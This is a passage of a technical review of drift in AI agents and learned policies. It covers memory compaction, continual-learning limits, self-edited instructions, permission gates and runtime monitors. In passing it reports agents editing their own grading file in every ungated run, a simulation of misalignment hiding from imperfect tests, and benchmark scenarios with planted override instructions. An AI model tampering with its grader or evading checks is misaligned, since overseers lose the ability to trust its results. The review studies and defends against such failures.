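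Most coding agents instead rewrite their history, a process called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in products such as OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. When the text passes a certain length, the software prompts the model to summarise it, and the summary replaces the history in all later calls. The next compaction summarises text that includes the previous summary. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

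These products often keep the full record on disk, so in principle they could write a fresh summary from it for every question. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would take about 26 minutes and cost about $13 each time.

### What a size limit doesn't guarantee

Compaction keeps the text short, but the result can still be wrong. Du uses "summarisation drift" to mean the gradual loss of rarely mentioned details over repeated summaries. In Du's example, a user tells an agent on the first day never to call the production database directly. The rule is in the first summary but is missing by the third, and the agent calls the database directly.

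That case is invented, and Du gives no measured rate of loss. If each rewrite independently kept a rule with probability 0.95, the rule would survive ten rewrites with probability 0.60 and fifty with probability 0.08. Real losses are probably less regular. Rules under a fixed heading in the summary may survive every rewrite unchanged, while a rule the user mentioned in passing may disappear at the first rewrite.

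Details can also change without disappearing. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary turns this into "likes spicy food" and a later one into "loves very spicy food". The agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings, even though its memory is no larger than before and nothing in it looks damaged.

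Tirmazi and colleagues prove how much space a memory needs for a given error rate. Suppose a sender has the whole history and may send a single message of at most B bits to a receiver, who then gets a question and has to answer it without asking anything back. The sender has to write the message before the question arrives. The smallest sufficient B is called the one-way communication complexity of the problem. It is also the smallest sufficient size for a compacted memory, because the summariser is the sender and the model that later reads the summary is the receiver.

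The theorem lets researchers compare a real summariser with the best achievable one. For questions of the form "was this item on the list?", a data structure called a Bloom filter is close to optimal. It never misses an item that was on the list, but sometimes wrongly reports one that wasn't. For 15,000 items, it needs about 18 kilobytes to keep the rate of these false positives at 1 per cent. Tirmazi and colleagues gave 15,000 items to Anthropic's compaction service and told it that only questions of this kind would follow. After compaction, the answers were close to random guessing and much worse than those of a Bloom filter of the same size. The researchers used a control experiment to trace the errors to the compaction step.

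An arbitrary list is unusually hard to summarize in prose because it has no gist, and a sensible agent would save it to a file. Still, the service was given advance notice of the questions and didn't preserve the information needed to answer them. A second compaction couldn't have recovered that information because it would have worked from the first one's output.

### Keeping what changes decisions

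When an agent has to drop something from memory, it should drop details that don't affect what it does. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) makes this precise with rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how much accuracy is lost at a given level of compression. Here the loss is measured by how much worse the agent's decisions become, rather than by how faithful the description is.

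Fix the question the agent currently faces. For a history h and an action a, let Δ(h, a) be the value of the best action for that history minus the value of a. A group of histories can share one memory state with a loss of at most ε exactly when there is a single action a with

Δ(h, a) ≤ ε for every history h in the group.

If two histories leave the agent with the same memory, it takes the same action after both, so that action has to be good enough for both.

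Suppose a coding agent must decide whether to release a new version of a program. The table gives the value of each action after three possible histories.

| Earlier events | Release now | Wait until 6 pm | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed at once; no restrictions | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Tests failed twice, then passed; no restrictions | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Tests passed at once; no releases before 6 pm | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

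The first two histories can share a memory state without loss, because releasing now is best after both. The first and third differ by a single clause, so a summariser that groups histories by similarity might well merge them. The best shared action would then be to ask the user, which loses 0.2 in each case. Releasing at once would lose nothing after the first history but everything after the third.

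The grouping depends on the question. If the user next asked how reliable the tests were, the agent would need to tell the first two histories apart. The theory therefore lets the choice of memory state depend on the current question. It limits the number of states available at that moment, but not the size of the underlying store. A compaction summary can't be tailored to each question in this way, because it has to work for questions that nobody has asked yet.

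Finding the best grouping is NP-complete even when all the values are known, so the paper's method, DeMem, builds one step by step. It splits a memory state only when the data show that two histories in it need different actions. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, DeMem scored 0.920 with GPT-4.1 mini, against 0.763 for replaying the full conversation and 0.693 for ordinary retrieval. The best competing memory system scored 0.906, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. There is stronger evidence for grouping histories by the actions they need: similarity of description hardly predicted whether records could serve the same answer, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

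### The Agent Cognitive Compressor

A designer can decide in advance what kinds of information the state must contain, instead of learning which distinctions matter. *AI Agents Need Memory Control Over More Context* (Bousetouane, January 2026) takes this approach with the Agent Cognitive Compressor. In one example, a user reports intermittent errors from a web server after switching on a new protocol, and adds that the server can't restart during business hours.

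The system begins each turn with recall. It searches an external store, using the new message and the previous state, and retrieves a few candidate records, such as an error log and a note of the recent change. A filter then checks these candidates and keeps only those relevant to the current decision. In the third step, commitment, a language model writes a new state:

state(t) = compress(message(t), state(t−1), checked records(t))

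The state has nine fixed fields, including the goal, the constraints, the objects involved, open uncertainties and references to evidence. In the example, the constraints rule out a restart but allow the server to reload its settings, and the open uncertainty is the cause, which nobody has confirmed. A program checks the format, and the new state completely replaces the old one. The agent then acts on the new state by replying or calling a tool, and the system adds the turn to the external store.

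Recall is separate from commitment, so a retrieved document can't enter the lasting state just because it resembled the query. But the format check can confirm only that a constraints field exists, not that it contains the right constraints. If the model leaves the ban on restarts out of one state, the ban can return only if a later search finds it, the filter keeps it and the model writes it back.

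Bousetouane compared the compressor with an agent that replayed its history and one that used retrieval, in 600 sessions of 50 turns each (30,000 turns in all). The scenarios covered IT operations, cybersecurity and healthcare. They included conflicting requirements, unsafe instructions planted in technical guides, and attempts to override earlier rules. A judge, itself a language model, wrote the questions and scored the answers. Its drift score for an answer was

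drift = (violated constraints + missing required elements)/active constraints

so one violation and one omission with ten active constraints would give 0.2. The judge also measured the share of unsupported claims. Both scores rose over the session for the other two agents and stayed near zero for the compressor, apart from small spikes. Bousetouane shows these results as graphs, without average values, and gives the number of records the retrieval agent fetched per turn as five in one place and three in another.

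The judge didn't know which agent had written which answer, which removes one source of bias, but the record it judged against is a larger problem. It compared every answer with its own record of the session, which it updated using only the user's messages and the record's previous version. This record was therefore also a rolling summary written by a language model. If the judge lost a constraint from the record, it would not penalise an agent for violating that constraint. If the replay agent correctly cited one of its own earlier answers, the judge could count the citation as unsupported, because the record left those answers out. Both effects would favour an agent that carries only the main goals and rules, and the evaluation had no human labels with which to measure their size. The measurements of memory size don't depend on the judge, and they show that the compressor's state stayed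 bounded while the replayed history grew almost linearly.

### A learned summary over 4,000 steps

Simple games have exact scores, so testing a policy on them doesn't require a judge. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue et al., 2026) uses them to test Recurrent Summary Memory, a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy keeps a buffer of up to 32 recent steps in full, plus a summary made of four lists of 256 numbers. When the buffer is full, the network writes a new summary from the old one and the buffer, then clears the buffer. It learns what to put in the summary only from the rewards that later decisions earn.

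The whole state takes up 249.9 kilobytes however long the run lasts, about 1 per cent of the size of a full history after 4,000 steps. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained the policy on tasks of at most 500 steps (about 15 rewrites) and then ran it for 4,000 steps (about 125 rewrites) without further training. In one game, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and then a door. In another, it looks for goals in a maze with scrambled controls. The table shows how many doors or goals it reached per 500 steps late in these runs, both when the room or maze stayed the same and when a new one replaced it at intervals.

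| Memory | Doors, same room | Doors, new rooms | Goals, same maze | Goals, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten summary | 46.0 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| Full history | 28.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Standard recurrent network | 40.6 | 1.6 | 19.1 | 16.1 |
| Recent steps only | 2.9 | 1.9 | 19.2 | 17.9 |
| Summary with additions | 45.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The full-history policy was not trained on such long inputs, so its collapse doesn't show that a full record is harmful in itself. In the unchanged maze, its performance declined even when the researchers cleared its memory at every new attempt.

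The last row shows a variant that adds each update to the old summary instead of replacing it. This corresponds to a = 1 in the recurrence, so nothing removes old errors. Over many maze attempts, the summary drifted steadily in one direction and became tens of times larger than the one that was replaced at each update. Replacing the summary provably keeps its numbers within fixed limits.

Those limits don't ensure that the contents are correct. After a change of room, the policy recovered in only about a third of cases and averaged 9.4 doors. When it started a fresh run with a blank summary, it averaged 29.1 doors in the same number of steps, so the old memory was worse than none. The drop was much smaller in the maze game, where the scrambled controls stayed the same and part of the memory remained useful. When the researchers gave the policy a summary from a different room, it tended to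 follow that room's layout on its next attempt and go to the wrong place for the key.

The long runs also provide little evidence about how well the policy retains facts that appear only once. In the key game, the agent finds the key again on every attempt and can refresh its memory of the location. Two other games required the policy to retain information it couldn't look up again. It did so almost perfectly, but those games lasted only long enough for three or four rewrites. An instruction from the first day of a long project, like the one in Du's database example, would have to survive many more.

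### State drift with the evidence in view

An agent can fail even when its memory has lost nothing. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a failure as state drift only if the text the model reads contains the relevant fact and the model still acts on a stale or incomplete version of it. In August they tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 306 questions about multi-session conversations, and supplied all the necessary evidence with each question. The model failed on 36. Two language models from different companies judged the failures and agreed that 16 were state drift, or 44 per cent of the failures and 5 per cent of the questions.

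In one case, a user discusses a 20-gallon fish tank at length, and also mentions a 5-gallon tank with a single fish and, once, a 1-gallon tank for a friend's child. When asked how many tanks there were, including the child's, the model answered two instead of three. It left out the tank the user had barely mentioned, though none of the facts were out of date. Such omissions seem to be common among the 16 cases, since ten came from questions that combine several sessions and only two from questions about an updated fact. The result is therefore stronger evidence about incomplete records than about stale ones.

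The judges often disagreed. DeepSeek's model classed 23 of the 36 failures as drift and GPT-4o classed 20, and they gave the same verdict in 69 per cent of cases. They would have agreed on about half by chance, giving a kappa of only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people also labelled 12 failures from several benchmarks, a sample deliberately weighted towards disputed cases. One found drift in 1 failure and the other in 3, while the judge found it in 6. Fan and colleagues therefore treat the judges' rates as upper limits.

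To avoid relying on such labels, they built a benchmark of 234 scripted scenarios in which a program computes the right answer by replaying every change, and also computes the wrong answer a careless reader would give. With the full conversation in its input, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the right answer 15 per cent of the time and the careless one 64 per cent of the time. A memory that marks facts as replaced when a new value arrives, and flags other facts that depended on them, raised accuracy to 36 per cent and lowered the rate of the careless answer to 49 per cent. Most of the benefit came from marking replaced facts. Because the researchers designed both the memory and the test scenarios, they regard the improvement as an upper limit.

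A method that needs less compute worked better on a sample of 60 scenarios. Before answering, the model lists in chronological order every value relevant to the question, then applies rules such as "later replaces earlier" and "recalculate anything derived". With one retrieval system, this raised accuracy from 28 to 72 per cent. A control that extracted relevant text of the same length, without tracing the changes, reached 57 per cent. The method only works if the conversation fits in the context window and the model knows the question when it writes the list. A summary of the same length written without the question did worse than no summary. This agrees with the communication argument, in which the sender has difficulty because it must write before the question arrives.

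### Conclusions that exist only in the reasoning

Much of an agent's history is its own reasoning. Whether that reasoning can be deleted once the agent has acted on it depends on where the conclusions are recorded, according to *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers examined points in agents' runs where the software could delete earlier reasoning, and recorded whether the agent later had to derive something again, reason further or change its plan. This happened in 67.3 per cent of cases when a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, and in 36.2 per cent when the agent had already written it into code, a file or another lasting record. Within the same task the gap was 20 percentage points instead of 31, so differences between tasks account for part of it.

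Deletion experiments support this explanation. An agent scored 0.872 on a set of rules with its full history, and the same with only its latest reasoning. Its score fell to 0.760 without the latest reasoning and to 0.675 without any reasoning. In another case, deleting the reasoning after the agent had saved the relevant code to disk made no difference. When the researchers hid an error message the agent had seen, the agent reran the command and got the same error.

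Their compression method removes up to 80 per cent of the reasoning blocks at each step, starting with the most predictable text, and leaves actions and results untouched. On 260 tasks, it raised the average score from 69.9 to 71.8 and used 18.5 per cent fewer tokens. But the whole gain came from security tasks, where the score rose from 47.8 to 70.7. Scores fell on coding, office and web tasks, with coding down 6.4 points.

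A tighter limit on memory doesn't always save work. In a comparison on 40 tasks, an agent with a short sliding window of recent history used 56 per cent more tokens than one with no compression, and scored 56.4 compared with 67.5. An agent that has lost a result may have to produce it again.

### Checking memory against a log

If repeated rewriting distorts a memory, one remedy is to keep the original records and correct the memory against them. Lam and colleagues proposed this in March as Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM). The agent can change its working memory, while a separate append-only log stores every raw observation. Before the agent adds to its memory, a gate checks that the new information doesn't contradict a protected set of core facts. A second gate filters what the agent reads by access rights, source and age. A reconciliation step periodically replays the log and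 corrects the memory.

Without reconciliation, errors of at most ε per update can add up steadily, as in the recurrence with a = 1. Reconciling every N updates, with a residual error of at most r each time, limits the total error to about N·ε + r. With ε = 0.01, the limit after 100 updates is 1 without reconciliation and 0.2 + r with reconciliation every 20 updates.

This limits error rather than size, but the theorem assumes that reconciliation works. In practice, a language model would probably have to read a log that may be far longer than its context window, and it could make new mistakes in the process. The log can also contain false observations, such as an incorrect tool result, which reconciliation would restore.

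Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a strict check for contradictions can reject a legitimate change, such as a user's new address. The age filter lowers a record's weight the longer the agent goes without retrieving it. Unless the designers exempt them, the filter could therefore remove important rules that rarely apply, which summaries also tend to lose.

SSGM is a conceptual design, and Lam and colleagues report no implementation or experiments. They predict that drift levels off with reconciliation and keeps growing without it, but leave this central hypothesis to be tested on runs of more than 100 turns.

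## Limiting how far a policy changes while it keeps learning

Some systems keep learning while in use. A robot may retrain after every attempt at a task, and a language-model agent may save new skills or rewrite its own instructions. Each change can be small enough to pass review, but the changes together can produce a policy that reviewers would not have approved at the start.

### Step limits and anchors

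One remedy is to cap the size of each update. If d is the distance between two versions of a policy, and no update moves the policy by more than δ, then after N updates

d(current, start) ≤ N·δ

If each update can move a policy by at most δ, then N updates can move it by at most Nδ. The policy moves that far only if every update is full-size and points in the same direction. With δ = 0.01, 500 updates can move it by up to 5. If the directions were random, the typical distance would be √N·δ, or about 0.22. Limiting the size of each update slows drift but doesn't set a fixed limit on the total.

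An anchor is a penalty for distance from the starting policy. If it removes 2 per cent of that distance at each update, the distance given by the recurrence with c = 0.01 levels off at 0.5. However, the anchor also prevents the policy from moving far from a poor starting policy.

An anchor limits a policy's total change only if the reference stays fixed. Some training methods regularly reset the reference to the current policy, which makes the anchor work like a step limit. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses this resetting. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a fixed reference for preserving the original model's abilities. It also describes "reference drift", in which the training reward rises steadily while the model moves further from the reference and does worse on held-out tests.

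For language models, the usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike a distance, the divergence between the first and last policies can exceed the sum of the divergences at each step. Between two normal distributions of equal width, it is proportional to the square of the gap between their means, so N equal steps in one direction, each with a divergence of κ, produce a total divergence of N²·κ. For example, a hundred steps of 0.001 produce a divergence of 10, although the steps sum to only 0.1.

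### Measurements on robot policies

*Simple Flow Gradient* compared the two kinds of limit on simulated robots. The policies first learned from demonstrations. Training then adjusted them toward actions that a second network, the critic, estimated would earn more reward.

The researchers measured changes in the policy's actions rather than its weights. They paired each of 32 states from the demonstrations with eight random inputs and compared the actions that two versions of the policy planned in these 256 cases. The distance is the root-mean-square difference between the plans. On the Tool Hang task, a plan has eight actions of seven numbers each, on a scale from −1 to 1, so a distance of 1.1 means a typical change of about 0.15 per number. Distance in weights would have been a poor guide because the effect of a change depended heavily on its direction. Moving the weights by 0.01% of their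 size in the direction that raised the critic's score halved the success rate, while a random change had to be about a hundred times as large to alter the actions by the same amount.

The step limit applies after each episode (one attempt at the task). The policy learns without this limit during the episode, and the software then scales the accumulated change down to at most δ. The table shows the results on Tool Hang with δ = 0.05.

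| Method | Distance from start | Length of path |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.3 | about 1,400 |
| Anchor | 1.1 | about 430 |
| Step limit | 2.3 | 80 |

The step limit removed most of the wandering but left the policy about twice as far from its start as the anchor did.

Staying close to the starting policy didn't preserve performance, however. The starting policy succeeded about half the time. With the anchor, success fell to zero almost at once, stayed there for a fifth to a third of training, then recovered to between 50 and 60 per cent. Without any limit, success stayed at zero for about half of training and ended between 33 and 55 per cent. The distance measure doesn't account for the direction of a change, and changes that followed the critic did more damage than random ones of the same size.

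The main test of the step limit used a much lower learning rate and δ = 0.01. Over the first 300,000 steps on Tool Hang, average success was 70 per cent with the limit and zero without it. The limit protected existing skill during training but did not noticeably improve final success, which was 91 per cent with it and 90 per cent without it. Halving δ lowered final success to 83 per cent.

All 445 updates in those first 300,000 steps reached the limit. Together they would have moved the policy 4.45 from its start if they had all pointed the same way, or about 0.21 if their directions had been random. The policy actually moved 1.00. On a kitchen task, adding a strong anchor to the step limit reduced the final distance from 1.78 to 0.38, but it also reduced the rate of completing all four subtasks from 99 per cent to 13 per cent, because it kept the policy close to a starting policy that had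 never completed all four.

Small updates also added up to a large drop in success on a task in which two arms pass an object. The typical update size stayed at about 0.01, but the success rate fell from just over 50 per cent to about 10 per cent in the first 200,000 steps. It later rose to about 80 per cent.

A limit also controls only the quantity it applies to. When the researchers capped the change in weights instead, the change in actions per update grew to nearly three times the intended size on the kitchen task. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models. The divergence in their responses stayed nearly flat during training, while the probabilities they assigned to the queries kept moving away from their original values. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a running budget for the whole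 response, with stricter limits on early tokens because they influence every token after them.

### Drift during reinforcement learning

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy drift" in a narrower sense, to mean that the behaviour a model samples during training moves away from the behaviour its updates assume. This mismatch within the training process is not a breach of the specification, and a model that avoided it entirely could still learn to cheat if the reward allowed it.

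They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate everyday applications. There were only 90 training tasks, and the model attempted each one 32 times in every one of 90 rounds. Pu and colleagues identify four causes of drift under such repetition:

- Without an anchor, training keeps reinforcing the same successful patterns, and the model stops trying alternatives. The fix is a penalty for divergence from the original model, which stays fixed as the reference.
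- If one batch of attempts serves for several updates, the later updates learn from behaviour that is no longer quite the model's own. The fix is a single update per batch.
- Averaging the loss within each attempt first gives each step of a long attempt less weight, although long attempts often contain the recoveries from errors. The fix is to weight every token the model produced equally.
- Partial credit rewards something other than success. The fix is to reward only attempts that pass every test.

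They then retrained the model with one fix removed at a time. Entropy measures how varied the model's choices remain.

| Training | Test tasks completed | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All four fixes | 79.5% | 0.217 |
| No anchor | 72.5% | 0.038 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% | 0.036 |
| Loss averaged per attempt | 74.1% | 0.140 |
| Partial credit | 77.7% | 0.194 |

The untrained model completed 22.8 per cent. All the trained versions earned at least 94 per cent of the possible reward on the training tasks, so the problem hardly showed in that score. The runs with and without the anchor were nearly identical for the first half of training, and entropy collapsed only after about round 70.

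Each row is a single training run, and Pu and colleagues treat the 1.8-point loss from partial credit as suggestive at most. The 17.4-point loss is large but hard to interpret, because using each batch twice also doubled the number of updates and halved the data used for each one. That run also had a standard limit on the size of updates, but the limit affected fewer than 0.3 per cent of tokens, and the variety of behaviour still collapsed.

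The anchor helped here with a weight of only 0.0001, a tenth of the minimum that *What Broke & Why* recommends, whereas the strong anchor on the kitchen task prevented learning. Pu and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 for a second experiment, on software repair. No single strength seems to suit every task.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

An agent can drift even when its weights stay the same, if it edits the text that guides it. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes five layers that can change: the original training, later alignment training, the agent's description of itself, its memory, and any updates to its weights during use. Changes can spread between layers. For example, an edited self-description affects what the agent stores in memory, and those memories remain after someone reverses the edit. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem.

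In a small experiment, GPT-4.1 mini answered five workplace questions, such as whether to install a security patch when information was incomplete. Its original description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and the edited one for decisive answers with few caveats. A second model rated the edited style from 1 to 7. The average was 2.0 with the original description and 7.0 with the edited one. When Tallam restored the original but kept the memory built up in the meantime, it was 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was

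(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The memory came from conversations in which users explicitly asked for speed and few caveats, so the agent may have been following their requests. No test combined this memory with the original description from the start, so the memory might have produced the same 5.4 without any edit.

A follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 used a neutral memory of 50 technical questions and answers. It compared numerical representations of the text to measure how far each answer's meaning had moved from the original. About 80 per cent of the change remained after the restoration. However, Tallam warns that any added text might alter the answers this much. For GPT-4o mini, the distance was 0.149 after the restoration and 0.153 with the edited description and no memory. The follow-up therefore doesn't establish that memory carried the edit forward.

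It also had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memory. Tallam points out that this would give the model exactly the same input as at the start, so any remaining difference would be random variation. When the weights are fixed, undoing every change to the text restores the behaviour. Restoring it by undoing only some of the changes is harder, as is knowing which ones to undo. Tallam recommends comparing the agent with its original baseline, since reviewing edits individually can miss their combined effect.

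### A fixed boundary around a changing agent

In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) let the agent change freely and fix only what it has permission to do. The operator records the agent's mandate, its prohibitions and a ceiling on its authority. Software turns this record into a digest, a cryptographic hash that anyone can recompute at start-up to check that the rules haven't changed. The agent's weights, memory and skills are outside the record and may influence which actions it proposes, but they have no write access to the rules or to the gate that enforces them. The system may tighten its own limits, but loosening them requires the operator's signature and changes the digest. *Governable Individuals* (2026), a companion paper, adds a signed log of the changes the agent makes within its limits.

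Like the safety filters for robots, the gate checks every action before it runs. It tests the action's effects and ignores its name. If an agent labels an edit "update value" but the edit alters the file that grades its work, the gate treats it as tampering. For each proposal, the gate estimates the set of possible effects and allows the action only if all of them lie within the ceiling. Over n checks, the theorem states that

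P(any action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term is the probability that the gate's estimate misses a forbidden effect at least once. The second covers actions that bypass the gate, and the third covers the substitution of a different set of rules with the same digest. Every executed action must pass the gate, and learning can't alter the gate or the ceiling, so a violation requires at least one of these three failures. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the sum of the three terms.

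A second theorem covers newly learned skills. Reading a secret and sending data over the network might each be acceptable alone, but doing one after the other leaks the secret. The gate must therefore count the flow of secret data as a separate effect. If it counts the effects of every possible interaction between skills in this way, any combination it admits stays within the ceiling, however many skills the agent learns.

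No term in the bound depends on whether the agent has learned good or bad principles. But δ_A has to hold for any action the agent may propose, and learning changes what it proposes. An error rate measured on the agent's current actions could be too low if the agent later finds actions that the gate misjudges, just as safety margins calibrated on one robot policy failed under others. Qin and colleagues don't claim to have a gate that is correct for fully open sets of actions, and note that the general problem is undecidable.

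Researchers tested four gates on 32 disguised attempts to reach forbidden files. A gate based on names let 24 through, while one that traced which files were opened let through none. However, the researchers had chosen the attacks in advance, and the tracing gate covered only files opened within the same process. In coding tasks with two small models, agents without a gate edited their own grading file in all 12 runs of each model's hardest task. The gate blocked every such edit, but the agents still didn't solve those tasks.

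The theorem limits only the agent's authority, so the quality of its work could deteriorate for months without a violation. A bad repair to a program, for example, has the same permitted effect as a good one. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines a related problem, whether a skill that an agent saves during one task is unsafe in a later one, and notes that research on agents' skills mostly optimises them for reuse.

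### Readable updates and changes to weights

Keeping an agent's learning in text of limited size lets people check it. A reviewer can read what the agent retained, compare it with the version that passed testing, and delete entries that look harmful. When the agent learns through changes to its weights, the reviewer usually has to infer from its behavior what it learned. If there is also no limit on how far the weights can change, the tests done before release become steadily less informative about the system in use.

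Keeping a policy's weights fixed can limit its capability. ReMe gave Qwen3-14B a memory of useful procedures without retraining it, and the model completed 42.0 per cent of the AppWorld test tasks. Pu and colleagues reached 83.2 per cent by training the same model and allowing it more steps at test time than during training. The gap is large, but it isn't a clean measure of what weight updates add, because the two systems used different software and settings.

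The effects of readable text can also be hard to predict. A reviewer may see a stored preference for quick answers without knowing how it will affect a decision about a security patch. Text is also easy to copy, so one bad lesson in a shared file can reach every agent that reads it. Testers can't easily reproduce months of accumulated memory before release, so they must repeat their tests while the agent is in use.

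Repeated testing may favour changes that the tests miss. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned becomes misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with the same imperfect tests. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, each agent had its own probabilities of drifting and of escaping detection. The share of aligned agents fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because selection removed the fastest drifters early. When fewer of the initial agents drifted slowly, hidden misalignment built up much faster.

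Clymer and colleagues' small experiment with real models was inconclusive. Misalignment hardly changed in a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and rose and then fell in GPT-4o mini. The researchers think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents but could still apply to more capable ones.

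## Detecting drift during a run and correcting it

Tests before release or between updates can miss a policy that goes wrong halfway through a real task. A monitor checks the policy during the run. It needs a reference for normal behaviour, a signal computed at each step, a threshold that triggers an alarm, and a response. For the lane-keeping car, the reference could be the middle of the lane, and the signal could be the car's distance from it. The monitor could hand control to the driver when that distance exceeds half a metre. For a language-model agent, the reference could be a list of rules, and the signal could be a count of how often the agent breaks them.

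### A running total of violations

Suppose an agent normally breaks a minor rule at 5 per cent of steps, and its operator wants to know if the rate rises to 10 per cent. The cumulative-sum method, a standard tool of industrial quality control, keeps a running score. Each step changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely the observation is at the higher rate than at the lower one:

violation: log(0.10/0.05) = +0.69
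clean step: log(0.90/0.95) = −0.054

The score never goes below zero, so a long period without violations can't offset later ones. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold, set here at 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. At that point, the evidence since the score was last zero favours the higher rate by 100 to 1.

At the normal rate, the score tends to fall and keeps returning to zero, and a false alarm occurs roughly once in 8,000 steps. At 10 per cent, the score gains 0.1 × 0.69 − 0.9 × 0.054, or about 0.021 per step, and reaches the threshold in roughly 220 steps (slightly fewer in practice, because the score cannot fall below zero). At 20 per cent, the score gains 0.095 per step and reaches the threshold in about 50 steps.

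The alarm therefore detects small drift late. Tasks in Lee's study of tool-using agents took about 20 rounds of tool calls on average, so a single run would usually end long before the alarm detected a doubling of the violation rate to 10 per cent. If the rate rises only to 7 per cent, the score has no upward trend. Halving the threshold roughly halves the wait but makes false alarms more than ten times as frequent. The harm grows less than the delay does, since the agent commits about 11 extra violations in 220 steps at the 10 per cent rate, compared with 7 or 8 in 50 steps at 20 per cent.

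### Guarantees that hold however often one looks

A conventional statistical test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm keeps that chance only if the operator looks at the data once. If the operator repeats the test after every step, the chance of a false alarm keeps growing. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a method whose guarantee covers all the looks at once. Their main example is a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and updates it every week. Under the hospital's contract, at most 5 per cent of the released answers may fail a rule-based check.

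The software releases an answer only if the model's uncertainty is below a cut-off. For each of 15 possible cut-offs, it keeps an imaginary betting account that starts at 1. With α as the permitted failure rate and λ as the size of the bet, every answer below the cut-off multiplies the account by

1 + λα if the answer passes the check
1 − λ(1 − α) if it fails

If the true failure rate is α or higher, the account doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so an account that reaches 1/δ is evidence that the cut-off is safe. The software uses the most permissive cut-off with enough evidence, and releases nothing if no cut-off has enough.

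With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, a pass multiplies the account by 1.025 and a failure multiplies it by 0.525, so one failure cancels about 26 passes. For δ = 0.05 spread over 15 cut-offs, the account has to reach about 490, which takes about 250 passes in a row. Khosravi and Huo prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of failures among released answers always stays below the sum of α, an allowance for drift, and a margin that can be large early in a deployment but shrinks as more answers are released.

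The proof assumes that the model changes only between rounds, that less confident answers fail at least as often as more confident ones, that the checker is deterministic, and that the failure rate drifts only within a stated budget. The method therefore assumes a bound on drift rather than supplying one. Unlike the cumulative sum, the account also lets past successes hide later failures. In the example, if an account has 500 more passes than it needs when the failure rate jumps to 20 per cent, then with a fixed bet the cut-off keeps its approval for about 110 more answers. Khosravi and Huo therefore restart the accounts at set intervals.

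In 480 replayed streams of questions, the failure rate among released answers never exceeded its limit. The same was true of 100 streams from five experiments in which the model kept training, where the software released at least half the answers. The limits in those experiments were between 15 and 40 per cent, far looser than the hospital's 5 per cent. When the researchers ordered the questions in a further 160 streams to be as misleading as possible, the failure rate again stayed within its limit, but the software released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the method avoids such refusals in every setting.

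The method is most useful when the operator gets the checker's verdict only after releasing an answer, because an operator who has the verdict earlier can hold back every answer that fails.

### Failure detectors for robots

A robot monitor can use the policy's internal activity and planned movements as well as its actions. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from internal activity in successful and failed runs, then estimates the likelihood of failure, even on new tasks. Because collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous, *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no failed runs. It uses two signals and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. The first measures how unfamiliar the internal activity is compared with the training data. The second measures disagreement between successive plans, which overlap because the policy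 plans more actions than it executes. Lasting disagreement suggests a problem.

The detector was scored on real robots by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means that some threshold catches every failure without a false alarm. The combined detector scored 1.00 with one policy on a kitchen task and 0.63 with another policy on a task with cups. It was more dependable across tasks than either signal alone, but on a task with blocks it scored 0.81, while plan disagreement alone scored 0.95. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that combining detectors in this way can increase false alarms.

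Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, split a policy's internal activity into features with names such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, they displaced objects so that 30 per cent of attempts failed. Their monitor caught 99 per cent of the failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs. The median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. A monitor that used the activity without splitting it caught 95 per cent of failures, with twice the false alarms and a median delay of 25 steps.

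The results on a real robot were much weaker. When the robot had to put a pot and its lid on a stove, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first. There were few attempts, and the main version did not clearly outperform chance on either task. The named features were also meant to explain failures, but the written diagnosis gave the right type for only 15 of 48 simulated failures of one policy.

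### When a robot alarm is worth acting on

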